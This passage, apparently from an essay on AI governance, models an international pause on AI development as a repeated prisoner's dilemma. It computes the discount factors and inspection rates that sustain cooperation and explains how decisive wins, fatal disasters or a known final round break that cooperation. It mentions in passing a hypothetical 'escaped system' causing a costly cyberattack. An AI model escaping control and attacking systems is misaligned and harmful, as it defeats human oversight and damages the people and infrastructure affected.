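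Repetition can do the same work as inspection. Suppose the two countries play the same prisoner's dilemma in round after round, and each sees what the other did in the previous round. They back a mutual pause with a grim trigger. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. A country that cheats gets 0.5 now and, because both then race forever, −0.45 in every later round, which is worth

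0.5 − 0.45δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by (1 − δ) turns this into a per-round average of 0.5 − 0.95δ, which is the inspection formula with δ in place of d. Mutual pausing is therefore an equilibrium if δ is at least about 53%. In standard notation, both thresholds equal (T − R)/(T − P). They match because a cheater in either game receives a mixture of T and P. With inspection, the cheater gets P with probability d. With repetition, the cheater gets P in all later rounds, which have a combined weight of δ.

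A discount factor of 53% is easy to meet. A country that discounts the future at 10% a year would meet it even if each round lasted more than six years. Adding inspections to repetition deters cheating further. If δ is 0.9 and the rival learns of cheating only when inspectors catch it, a 12% chance of detection in each round is enough to deter it, because a cheater who escapes once gains little and faces the same risk if it tries again.

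These figures are reassuring only if the game repeats. In the theory of repeated games, the players play the same game again regardless of what happened before (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2012). This assumption fits a series of small steps fairly well. A company that secretly trains a somewhat better model gains customers for a few months, its rivals notice, and everybody faces a similar choice about the next model. But the assumption fits a decisive win badly, because a country that has already lost can't punish the winner in the next round. In Abraham and colleagues' model, for example, AGI is a one-time event that ends the game.

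If one round of secret racing has a 20% chance of being decisive, after which the winner gets 0.5 in every later round, the minimum discount factor needed to sustain a pause rises from 53% to 66%. If the chance is 40%, the minimum rises to 88%. If the chance is above about 47%, no discount factor is high enough to sustain a pause.

The payoff for disaster causes a similar difficulty. If each round carries a 5% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over 14 rounds is more than 50%, and a disaster that ruined everyone would end the game. Repeating the matrix therefore makes sense only if its "disaster" is an accident that the players survive, such as a costly cyberattack by an escaped system. For a disaster that nobody survives, the modeller needs a game that can end, like those of Fudenberg and Koh.

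A known final round would also undermine cooperation. Both countries would race in that round because they would have no future cooperation to lose. Knowing this, they would have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin confirm that the only equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed last round is for both players to defect, the equivalent of racing, in every round. They add that anecdotes and experiments suggest people often cooperate anyway when the game is long. Nobody knows when or whether AGI will arrive, so the AI race has no fixed last round. But a government that became convinced that the next training run would be decisive would have reason to treat it as the last round.

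Whether a pause can last therefore depends largely on whether progress comes in steps that a rival can still respond to. Some evidence already exists, such as the four months DeepSeek took to match OpenAI's o1. A better record would show, for each major advance, how long rivals took to learn of it and to match it, and whether those delays are growing or shrinking.
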